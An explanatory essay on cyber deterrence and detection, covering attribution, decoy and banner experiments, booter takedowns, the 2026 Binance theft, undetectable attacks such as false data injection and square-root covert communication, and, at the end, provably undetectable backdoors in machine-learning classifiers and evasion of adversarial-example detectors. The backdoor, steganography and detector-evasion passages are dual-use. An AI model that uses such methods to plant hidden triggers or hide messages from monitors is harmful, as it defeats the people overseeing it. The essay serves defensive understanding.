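An attacker on the internet can work through hijacked machines in several countries and imitate another group's tools. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in their 2015 article *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that investigators reduce their uncertainty about who attacked by degrees, although many people had concluded from these tactics that investigators either solve attribution or fail to. Rid and Buchanan also argued that investigators' success depends partly on how much a government is willing to invest.

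How much certainty a defender needs depends on the remedy. Suppose the company traces its stolen customer file to a rented server abroad. That is enough to block the server's address. If the server's owner hands over the payment records, investigators may be able to link the theft to a group that has rented servers in the same way before. But prosecutors need a person's name, which investigators may not have even when they are almost certain which group it was. A government that wants to sanction another country has to connect the group to that country's leaders.

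Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2015 that attribution is easier for the attacks that matter most. A complicated attack on a valuable target gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim will spend more on finding the culprit. If Lindsay is right, the failure to deter thousands of petty intrusions is weak evidence that governments cannot deter a major one.

Nye also treats attribution as a matter of degree, and points out that a government may have to convince the attacker and the public as well as itself. This can be difficult if the best evidence is an intercepted message, because publishing it would reveal how the government obtained it. If the government keeps the message secret, it has to ask people to take its word, whereas in Asharov and Orlandi's system, Bob can publish a certificate that proves Alice cheated.

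### Warnings on decoy computers

Criminologists have tested how real intruders respond to the threat of punishment by letting them break into decoy computers. Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up such computers at an American university for *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). Each rejected a fixed number of login attempts and then let the intruder in. Some displayed a banner saying that unauthorised use was illegal, that the system recorded all activity and that the university might pass evidence to the police.

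The banner didn't make intruders leave immediately or come back less often. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, the first experiment recorded 520 incidents on 42 computers with the banner and 451 on 44 without it, or about 12 per computer with the banner and 10 without. This difference could easily be due to chance. However, incidents were significantly shorter on computers with the banner. For repeated incidents, this effect was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection, which are presumably more useful to an intruder.

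Two later experiments looked at what intruders did once they were inside. Wilson and colleagues (2015) assigned each of 660 compromised computers a short surveillance banner, visible surveillance software, both or neither. The banner didn't significantly reduce the chance of an intruder typing commands during the first visit or of another visit. Testa and colleagues (2017) found that a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked through files or changed who could open them. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective".

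The three publications may not be fully independent. Testa and colleagues used 502 computers, as did Maimon and colleagues in their second experiment, so the two papers may cover the same intrusions.

Criminologists call it "restrictive deterrence" when offenders carry on but change their behaviour to reduce the risk of capture. A shorter visit could be an example, and its value to the defender depends on the attack. Halving the visit may halve the amount of spam an intruder sends from the server, but an intruder who needs five minutes to copy the customer file can still copy all of it if the visit is cut from an hour to half an hour.

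The banners may have had so little effect for several reasons. Intruders typed commands in only 1,318 of the 2,942 incidents that Wilson and colleagues recorded, so many of the others may have involved programs that can't read a warning. Intruders who did read the warning had little reason to think the university could identify them. The decoys also attracted people willing to guess passwords on unfamiliar machines. Maimon told START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, that the 2014 results may not apply to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

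### Telling professional testers about decoys

Decoys can also work as a defence, because an attacker who knows that some machines are fake can't tell which attempts will be wasted or raise an alarm. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the Tularosa Study, an experiment in which 139 professional security testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but resisted every attack. They also told some testers in each half that there might be deception on the network.

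After excluding some sessions, the researchers compared 123 testers. The table shows the average number of successful attacks that testers reported and the average number of alerts for attacks using EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers left open on several machines.

| Group | Testers | Successful attacks reported | EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
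| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys hindered the testers. At least 52% of the commands that named a target's address were aimed at a decoy. Six testers on networks with decoys were seen downloading valuable files, compared with 13 on networks without them, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

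A warning about deception had no statistically significant effect without decoys, even though some testers in that group blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. Decoys and a warning together seem to have hindered testers more than decoys alone. But warned testers weren't more cautious at first. They set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers were hunting for the deception.

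This behaviour helps a defender who is monitoring the network. Every tester on a network with decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. These alerts are rarely false, because legitimate users have no reason to contact a decoy. In *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, decoys and other deception inside the attacked machines prevented testers from completing a theft.

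The Tularosa Study is much better evidence for hindering attackers than for deterring them. The testers were paid to attack the network and faced no penalty if they set off an alarm, so they had no reason to give up. A criminal might be more careful and would usually have more time than the one day the testers had. More than half of the testers said their normal assignments lasted at least a week.

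### Police action against services that sell attacks

Police have repeatedly tried to deter people from buying denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of police action with data from decoy machines that attackers had tried to use to amplify their traffic. It used the long-term trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods with far fewer. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to study two later waves of website seizures.

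| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
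| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | no clear change | – |

These figures may overstate what the police achieved. Collier and colleagues first found the five periods with unusually few attacks and then matched them to events. They had more than a dozen events to choose from, so some matches could be coincidental. They found no consistent effect of highly publicised court cases. The 2022 seizures took place shortly before Christmas, and two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used also showed a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures.

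Even a real fall in attacks after booters are seized isn't necessarily deterrence, because the seizures also make attacks harder to buy. More than half of the booters seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, but their new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Some customers may have been afraid to return, and others may not have found the new address. Total attacks recovered within about six weeks, so many customers probably found another supplier or method.

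Some attackers also retaliated. In the weeks after the Webstresser seizure, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably because the Dutch police had led the operation.

Search advertisements are a better test of deterrence because they don't take any booter offline. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but that its apparent effect vanished soon after it ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

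The advertisements may have worked partly by correcting customers' beliefs, since many wrongly thought that using a booter was legal or that the police wouldn't act against it. Someone who stops on learning that an act is a crime may not have been weighing the chance of capture. Correcting such beliefs is unlikely to deter a professional thief, who already knows that theft is illegal.

Police have since extended the approach. In April 2026, 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, took down 53 domains and made four arrests, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). With so few arrests, the warnings can deter customers only if they expect much harsher treatment next time or overestimate their risk. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on a hacking forum than researchers had found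 five years earlier, though in a small number of posts.

The market for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for hire, has not disappeared. American authorities seized the booter NightmareStresser in September 2026, after already seizing one of its domains in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the same month that denial-of-service attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, as attackers used very large networks of hijacked machines. Harm can therefore fall by less than the number of attacks does.

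### Employees who know they are monitored

Employers can punish more easily than the police, because they know who their employees are and can dismiss them. In a field experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied call-centre workers who could raise their pay by falsely reporting that someone had promised a donation. The researchers varied how often the employer appeared to check. A significant share of workers cheated more when checks seemed rarer, as the expected-penalty calculation predicts. But a substantial share didn't respond, and whether workers responded was related to how well they felt their employer treated them.

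Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found a similar effect in 392 American restaurants whose owners introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, mainly because employees changed their behaviour rather than because the thieves left. Some employees may have switched to methods that the software couldn't recognise, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

These studies suggest that a company can deter some of its staff from misusing the customer file by telling them it checks the access log. The threat is weaker for an employee who is about to leave, or who sells the whole file for more than the job is worth.

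### The Binance theft

Governments are much harder to punish than employees. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance noticed the theft within minutes and investigators named a culprit within days, so slow detection can't explain why deterrence failed.

Binance had already detected the attackers once. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they infected an engineer's computer in June with a tampered software download. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that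 employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the system that authorises payments.

The first transfers left Binance at 20:05 UTC. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reports that the main phase of the theft lasted about 20 minutes. According to Binance's account, summarised in Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, an internal alert followed the first large transfers, at about the time 18,270 bitcoin (roughly $1.47 billion) were leaving.

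Binance then suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued because the attackers had recorded permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that let their own program move Binance's money without using the exchange's withdrawal system. Staff had to work out how to revoke these permissions, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, almost four hours after the first. An alarm between 20 and 29 October could have prevented the whole loss.

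Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. They could do this largely because the companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze them wherever they are. Binance protected its customers by replacing nearly all the missing assets with its own money, but the thieves may still have kept up to $3.5 billion.

Attribution was also fast. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two private firms blamed a North Korean group within a day, and the FBI did so on 31 October. The FBI also listed 628 addresses that held or moved stolen money and asked companies to block them. A company can block an address without knowing who controls it, so the list was useful even to companies that doubted the attribution.

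The FBI's statement was less useful as a basis for punishment. It named no individuals, as IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes, and the FBI didn't publish its evidence, according to Monitorul de Galati's *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord în jaful de 6,3 miliarde* (2026). The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation". Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that evening, "We don't know if it's North Korea." Roberts had described friendly governments that distrusted American evidence, but in this case the president publicly questioned his own government's finding.

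Earlier penalties had not stopped North Korean thefts. In 2018, the United States charged a North Korean programmer over attacks including the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft, in which the thieves took $81 million. Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on North Korean hacking groups in 2019. The FBI later blamed the same unit for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and for the Binance theft, which was four times as large.

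The penalties may have reduced the thefts even though the sums stolen grew, because there is also much more cryptocurrency to steal than in 2016, and nobody knows how much North Korea would have stolen without the penalties. But there are good reasons to expect a weak effect. An American court can't imprison someone who stays in North Korea, and a country already under extensive sanctions has less to lose from new ones. Sanctions may even make stolen money more valuable to a government that has few other ways to earn foreign currency.

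Binance's defences probably couldn't have deterred the thieves either. The company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only success in 58 attempts and brought in $3.5 billion, the average attempt earned about $60 million. Blocking 98% of attempts would then deter only attackers who spent more than that on each one. The real profit was smaller, because laundering is expensive and some of the money may still be frozen, but an attempt such as a fake job interview costs very little.

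### Whether governments can deter other governments

Some scholars conclude from cases like this that deterrence doesn't work against states online. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence is not a credible strategy for cyberspace, where states are in constant contact and always have opportunities to attack. On this view, defenders should keep disrupting their opponents' operations instead of expecting threats to restrain them. Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, explain that a deterrent threat should be clear, proportionate and credible. Such threats are difficult to make against hostile acts short of war, which are continuous and often hard to attribute.

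Lindsay and Nye think deterrence can still work against the gravest attacks. A government that tolerates espionage might respond with military force if a cyberattack killed thousands of people, and it would spend far more to find out who was responsible. States have spied and stolen online for decades, but they have rarely used computers to cause destruction comparable to a bombing. If they are right, the Binance theft shows only that even a very large theft is too small for a state to expect serious retaliation.

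The rarity of highly destructive attacks is weak evidence that deterrence works, because states may have been unable to carry them out or may have preferred to keep spying on a working network. Suppose the chance of a decade without such an attack is 95% if deterrence works and 80% if it doesn't. After a quiet decade, someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should be only about 54% confident that deterrence works (0.95/1.75).

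Vonk and colleagues suggest judging deterrence by its cumulative effect, so that a single attack doesn't count as failure if the defender's responses gradually change the opponent's behaviour. This is reasonable for crimes that governments can't stop altogether, but it requires knowing whether attacks are becoming rarer or less harmful, and many go undetected. Governments also seldom know why an opponent held back. Vonk and colleagues simulated a cyberattack on critical infrastructure to compare possible responses, but they had to estimate each response's deterrent effect from the literature and expert opinion. The simulation can help a government choose between responses if those estimates are right, but it can't show that the responses deter anyone.

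## Attacks that leave nothing to detect

Binance noticed within minutes that it had been robbed, but some attacks leave the defender nothing to notice. An attacker may change nothing, forge several readings so that they agree, or hide small changes among random ones. A detector also can't work out everything about a program, even if it can read every line. These attacks are undetectable only to a defender with a particular kind of access, so another sensor or record can sometimes expose them.

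### Recording traffic to decrypt it later

Suppose the company sends its customer file to a branch office over the internet. Someone who controls a machine along the route can copy the data as it passes. The file still arrives complete and on time, and the logs at both ends look the same as if no one had copied it.

The company would need a sensor on the route to notice this passive interception. Some taps on a fibre-optic cable divert a little of the light, and measuring equipment can detect the loss. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys in a form that eavesdropping disturbs. But if a network operator's machine makes the copy, the company is unlikely to have a sensor there.

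Companies therefore rely on encryption to make the copy useless. The encryption has to remain unbroken for as long as the data is sensitive, because the attacker can store the copy and wait. Two machines with no prior contact usually agree on a secret key using public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a White House memorandum to federal agencies, says no such computer is known to exist but one may appear in the coming decade. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

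If the company sends medical records in 2028 that must stay secret for 20 years, and someone can break the encryption in 2035, the records are exposed for the last 13 of those years. Better encryption introduced in 2034 would not protect them. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable says that policymakers often pay for security after an incident, and that "if we do that in this case, we lose."

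The victim may not notice the decryption either, since it happens on the attacker's computer. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, points out that a quantum computer could also forge the digital signatures that prove who runs a server or issued a software update. But a forgery is an active attack that somebody might discover. An attacker with a fast quantum computer might therefore only decrypt recorded traffic and keep this ability secret, as the Allies did when they could read German Enigma messages in the Second World War.

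In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods believed to resist quantum computers. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage the older public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. OMB wants agencies to switch their most sensitive systems to quantum-resistant ways of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures during 2031. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Britain's cybersecurity authority wants large organisations to have a plan for the switch by 2028 and finish it by 2035.

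These dates may be too late. In spring 2026, Google announced a much faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, and the group Oratomic estimated that one type of quantum computer would need only about 10,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, to break this cryptography. In response, Cloudflare set itself a deadline of 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that the company has since moved the deadline to 2027.

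Protection against recording is further along than protection against forgery. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of human web traffic to Cloudflare using post-quantum encryption passed half in October 2025. The share had reached 73% by December 2026. But only 18% of origin servers, the websites' own machines behind Cloudflare, support it. A customer's data may therefore be well protected on its way to Cloudflare but travel on to the website under older encryption, where an eavesdropper can still record it to decrypt later.

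The new methods could have weaknesses too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm that attacks some of the mathematics behind two of the three standards. Unreleased versions of its AI model Claude found the algorithm. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the algorithm beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. On 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its standards, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*.

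Cryptographers interviewed about the result advised organisations to keep switching, because RSA takes far fewer quantum resources to break. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that one of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommended combining several methods. If two machines derive their key from an old and a new method together, an attacker has to break both. This is especially useful against recording, because the company can't re-encrypt a copy that someone else already has.

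### False readings that agree with each other

An attacker who changes data can escape detection if the changed data passes every check. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described such an attack on power grids in their 2009 paper *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

A grid's control centre works out the electrical state of the network from meter readings. In the simplest model, the readings z and the unknown state x satisfy

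z = Hx

where H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read for any state. There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre can check the readings against each other. Real meters are slightly inaccurate, so its program finds the state that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, called the residual, is too large.

Suppose there are two unknowns, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 4, and three meters that measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The true readings are 10, 4 and 6. If an intruder changes only the first reading to 15, the control centre gets 15, 4 and 6, which don't agree because 15 − 4 is 11, not 6. But if the intruder also changes the third reading to 11, all three agree and the operator believes that x₁ is 15.

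| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| One false reading | 15 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Two matching false readings | 15 | 4 | 11 | Yes |

In general, the attacker chooses the error c that the operator should make about the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The control centre then receives

z + a = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

The meters would give exactly these readings if the true state were x + c. In the example, c is (5, 0) and a is (5, 0, 5). Even when the meters are inaccurate, the best-fitting state shifts by c and the residual stays the same, as *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes.

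A stricter alarm threshold limits the damage from many hidden attacks on sensors, but it doesn't help here because the residual stays the same however large c is. The operator could still reject a value for another reason, for example if it exceeds what the power line can carry.

The attacker needs to know H and to control enough meters at once. This usually takes a lot of coordination, although in some grids a few meters are enough. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) describes how an attacker could profit by placing bids and then making certain lines appear congested, which could shift local electricity prices in the bids' favor.

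The operator can make the attack detectable by securing some of the meters against tampering. If the first two are secure, the attacker cannot change the readings for x₁ or x₂, so both parts of c must be zero, which makes a zero as well. If the attacker still changes the third reading, the readings become 10, 4 and 11, which are inconsistent.

Securing any two of the three meters is enough, because x₁ and x₂ can be calculated from any two readings. If only the first meter is secure, the attacker can still send 10, 9 and 1. In general, the operator must be able to calculate the whole state from the secure meters alone. Adding meters that the attacker can also control doesn't meet this requirement, but it forces the attacker to falsify more readings.

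### Small changes hidden in noise

Other attacks alter what the defender sees, but so slightly that the change is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a sensor reads "high" half the time in normal operation and 60% of the time during an attack. The defender would learn almost nothing from ten readings but could tell from 10,000 whether an attack was under way.

Relative entropy measures how much a typical reading helps to tell the two situations apart. If P(i) is the probability of reading i in normal operation and Q(i) its probability under attack, then

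D = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i))

D is zero if the attack leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, if the defender fixes the false alarm rate and collects a large number n of independent readings, the probability of missing the attack shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD).

D is about 0.029 if the attacker raises the share from 50% to 60%, but only about 0.00029 if the attacker raises it to 51%. A change one tenth as large gives about one hundredth of the evidence per reading. To keep the rates of false alarms and missed attacks both at 5%, the defender needs about 270 readings in the first case and 27,000 in the second.

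An attacker can have a larger total effect without leaving more evidence by making smaller changes over a longer time. If each change has size s, the total effect after n readings is proportional to ns, and the evidence against the attacker is proportional to ns². To keep the evidence constant as n grows, the attacker has to shrink s in proportion to 1/√n, so the total effect grows only in proportion to √n.

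*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved this square-root law for hidden radio messages. A sender tries to reach a receiver while a third person, listening through random noise, tries to tell whether anyone is transmitting. In n signals, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the listener's judgement little better than a guess. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the listener becomes almost certain to notice or the receiver can't read the message reliably.

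If the sender can hide 1,000 bits in a million signals, they can hide only 10,000 in 100 million, so the average per signal falls towards zero as the number of signals grows. The sender and the receiver normally need to agree on a secret in advance, but *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that they don't need one if the receiver hears the sender better than the listener does. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes that the same law applies to steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files such as photographs.

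The thief who copies a few customer records every night faces a similar limit under ideal conditions. If taking 1,000 records over 100 days carries an acceptable risk of detection, the thief can take only 2,000 over 400 days at the same risk. Continuing at ten a day would yield 4,000 in that time, but would give the company increasingly strong evidence if it keeps its logs and analyses the whole period together.

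This assumes the company knows exactly how many records its staff normally open. If it doesn't, it can't tell whether a slightly higher average comes from theft or from a busy year, and the thief can keep stealing at a steady rate. Similarly, a radio sender can hide a constant number of bits per signal if the listener is unsure how strong the background noise is, according to *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017). Measuring normal activity precisely therefore helps defenders expose more of these attacks, as do collecting more data and using less noisy sensors. In the radio model, halving the noise power at the listener's receiver roughly halves the number of bits the sender can hide.

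More data does not help if D is exactly zero. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller that sends orders to a device that an attacker has taken over. The controller observes how the state of the system changes but receives information about how well the system performed only at the end. For example, the controller could be a program that orders a pump to keep a tank filled. It monitors the water level at every moment but receives the pump's electricity use only when the bill arrives.

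In one of their examples, the device can take three actions in a certain state. The controller always orders action A.

| Action | Chance of each of the two next states | Value to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 20% | 5 |
| B | 50% and 50% | 3 |
| C | 80% and 20% | 4 |

If the device takes action C instead, the controller loses 1 every time, but the pattern of states stays the same, so no record of the states, however long, can reveal the substitution. Action B would do more damage, but it changes the pattern, with a D of about 0.28. In the long run, the chance of missing a substitution of B falls by about 18% each time the system passes through this state.

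Santi and colleagues prove that a device with a fixed strategy can stay hidden forever only if it leaves all the probabilities of moving from one state to another unchanged. A device that only has to stay hidden for a limited time can do more harm, for instance by occasionally taking action B.

The controller could expose action C by measuring performance at every step. An electricity meter on the pump would show the waste at once, but a more accurate water gauge would not. When such a meter is impossible, Santi and colleagues suggest choosing a strategy that performs somewhat worse if hidden deviations from it would do less damage.

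### Programs that contradict their detector

The controller lacks a measurement it needs, but a company that receives a program can have the complete code and still be unable to determine whether the program is malicious. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that no detector can always correctly decide whether a program is a virus, which is a program that copies itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs.

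The proof starts by assuming the opposite. Suppose there is a detector D that examines any program and always correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can then write a program that contains D and does the following:

1. It runs D on its own code.
2. If D answers "virus", it does nothing harmful.
3. If D answers "not a virus", it infects another program.

If D outputs "virus", the program never infects anything, and if D outputs "not a virus", the program infects another one. D is wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right.

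The proof holds no matter how long D takes, so faster computers don't get around it. It does assume that programs can use as much memory as they need. On a computer with fixed memory, a detector could in principle follow the program through every state the machine can reach. But even 4,000 bytes of memory, about the size of some of Cohen's experimental viruses, can be in 2^32,000 different states.

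Cohen also considered detectors that watch what a program does instead of reading its code. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, so the defender has to define which uses are legitimate. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, can count as a virus under Cohen's definition if someone uses it to produce a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on the text it receives, so a behavioural detector would have to judge that text in advance, which brings back the problem of detecting a virus by reading code.

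The theorem shows that every detector gets at least one program wrong, but not that it gets many wrong or that those programs are common. Cohen points out that any particular virus can be caught by a detector built for it. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, a program can stop it by refusing to run files that begin with that line. The attacker can change the line to 123456, and the defender can then update the detector. Cohen also describes a virus that inserts random, harmless instructions into each new copy, so the copies look different but do the same damage.

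A detector can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes returning "don't know" or a wrong answer. Cohen suggested tolerating both false alarms and missed viruses, as anomaly detectors do, to catch many viruses. Evans (2017) likewise concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice, even though none can work in every case.

Defenders can detect an infection by its effects. They can compare installed programs with reference copies, as James P. Anderson Co. proposed for operating systems in 1980. This reveals any program that a virus has altered, even if no detector recognised the virus beforehand. Defenders still have to check whether a legitimate update made the change, and the comparison will miss a malicious program that copies a customer file without altering other programs.

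## Undetectable attacks on machine-learning models

Cryptographers have proved that some machine-learning models can be tampered with in a way that no practical detector can find. This is a stronger result than Cohen's, which rules out only a perfect virus detector. Machine-learning models learn rules from examples and store them as large collections of numbers, called weights, which people can't read the way they read ordinary program code. The proofs depend on what the defender can examine, and the tampering researchers have tried on real language models is often much easier to find.

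### A backdoor in a loan classifier

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the firm may have planted a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the classifier misbehave on inputs only the firm knows how to produce. The firm could then sell applicants advice that guarantees approval, such as requesting $20,017.43 instead of $20,000.

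*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input very slightly so that the classifier puts it in the opposite category.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one. To make this precise, suppose a detector examines a classifier and either flags it or doesn't. The detector's advantage is

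|P(flag | backdoored) − P(flag | honest)|

A detector that flags 90% of backdoored classifiers and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.8, the difference between the two rates. A detector that guesses has an advantage of zero. The two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed.

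### Why finding the backdoor would mean forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that opens when an application meets n secret yes-or-no conditions. An ordinary application meets all of them with probability 2^(−n). If n is 100, the chance that any of a billion test applications opens the backdoor is less than 1 in 10^21. But someone who reads the classifier's weights can find the conditions and learn how to meet them.

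The firm can solve this problem with a digital signature. Signing a message takes a secret key, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The firm adds this check to an ordinary classifier, which then treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it gives its ordinary answer.

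The altered classifier therefore differs from the original only on applications that contain a valid signature. If the bank could efficiently find even one such application, it could also forge signatures efficiently. The proof assumes that nobody can, as do people who rely on signed software updates. Reading the weights doesn't help the bank produce a signature, because they contain only the public key. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't make a new one.

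### Testing a model and inspecting its weights

The bank may be able to tell that the classifier has a backdoor even if it cannot find an application that opens it. The proof that the signature backdoor is undetectable assumes that the bank has only black-box access, meaning that it can submit applications and see the answers but cannot look inside the classifier. With white-box access, the bank can inspect all the weights and may notice that part of the classifier checks signatures. It could then remove that part, or use it to recognise doctored applications.

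Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that inspection cannot detect, but only for two simple kinds of neural network with a single hidden layer. The trainer chooses the first layer's weights at random and learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. A dishonest firm can follow the prescribed procedure and use the prescribed data, tampering only with the random numbers to give them a hidden pattern. For one kind of network, finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems, on which much post-quantum cryptography relies. For the other, it would require solving a statistical problem that researchers believe is hard.

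| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Works in | any classifier | two simple kinds of network |
| Can the bank detect it by testing? | No | No |
| Can the bank detect it by inspecting the weights? | Possibly | No |
| Can someone who has seen a doctored input make others? | No | Yes |

The random-number backdoor is easier to copy because the firm activates it by adding the same secret key to every input. Anyone who obtains both versions of an application can subtract the original from the altered version to get the key.

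Modern neural networks usually start with random weights too, but training then adjusts all the layers many times, which might destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive training. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, still describes backdoors that withstand inspection as possible only for a limited class of models. So there is no proof that a thorough inspection must fail for the large models that companies use. The bank may also be able to neutralise a backdoor that it can't find.

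### Detecting inputs altered to fool a model

Attackers can also exploit mistakes that nobody planted. They can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Training classifiers to resist them proved difficult, so many researchers tried to detect them instead.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of adversarial examples and found ways around all of them. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. The detectors looked for properties that their designers thought all adversarial examples shared, but attackers could make examples without those properties.

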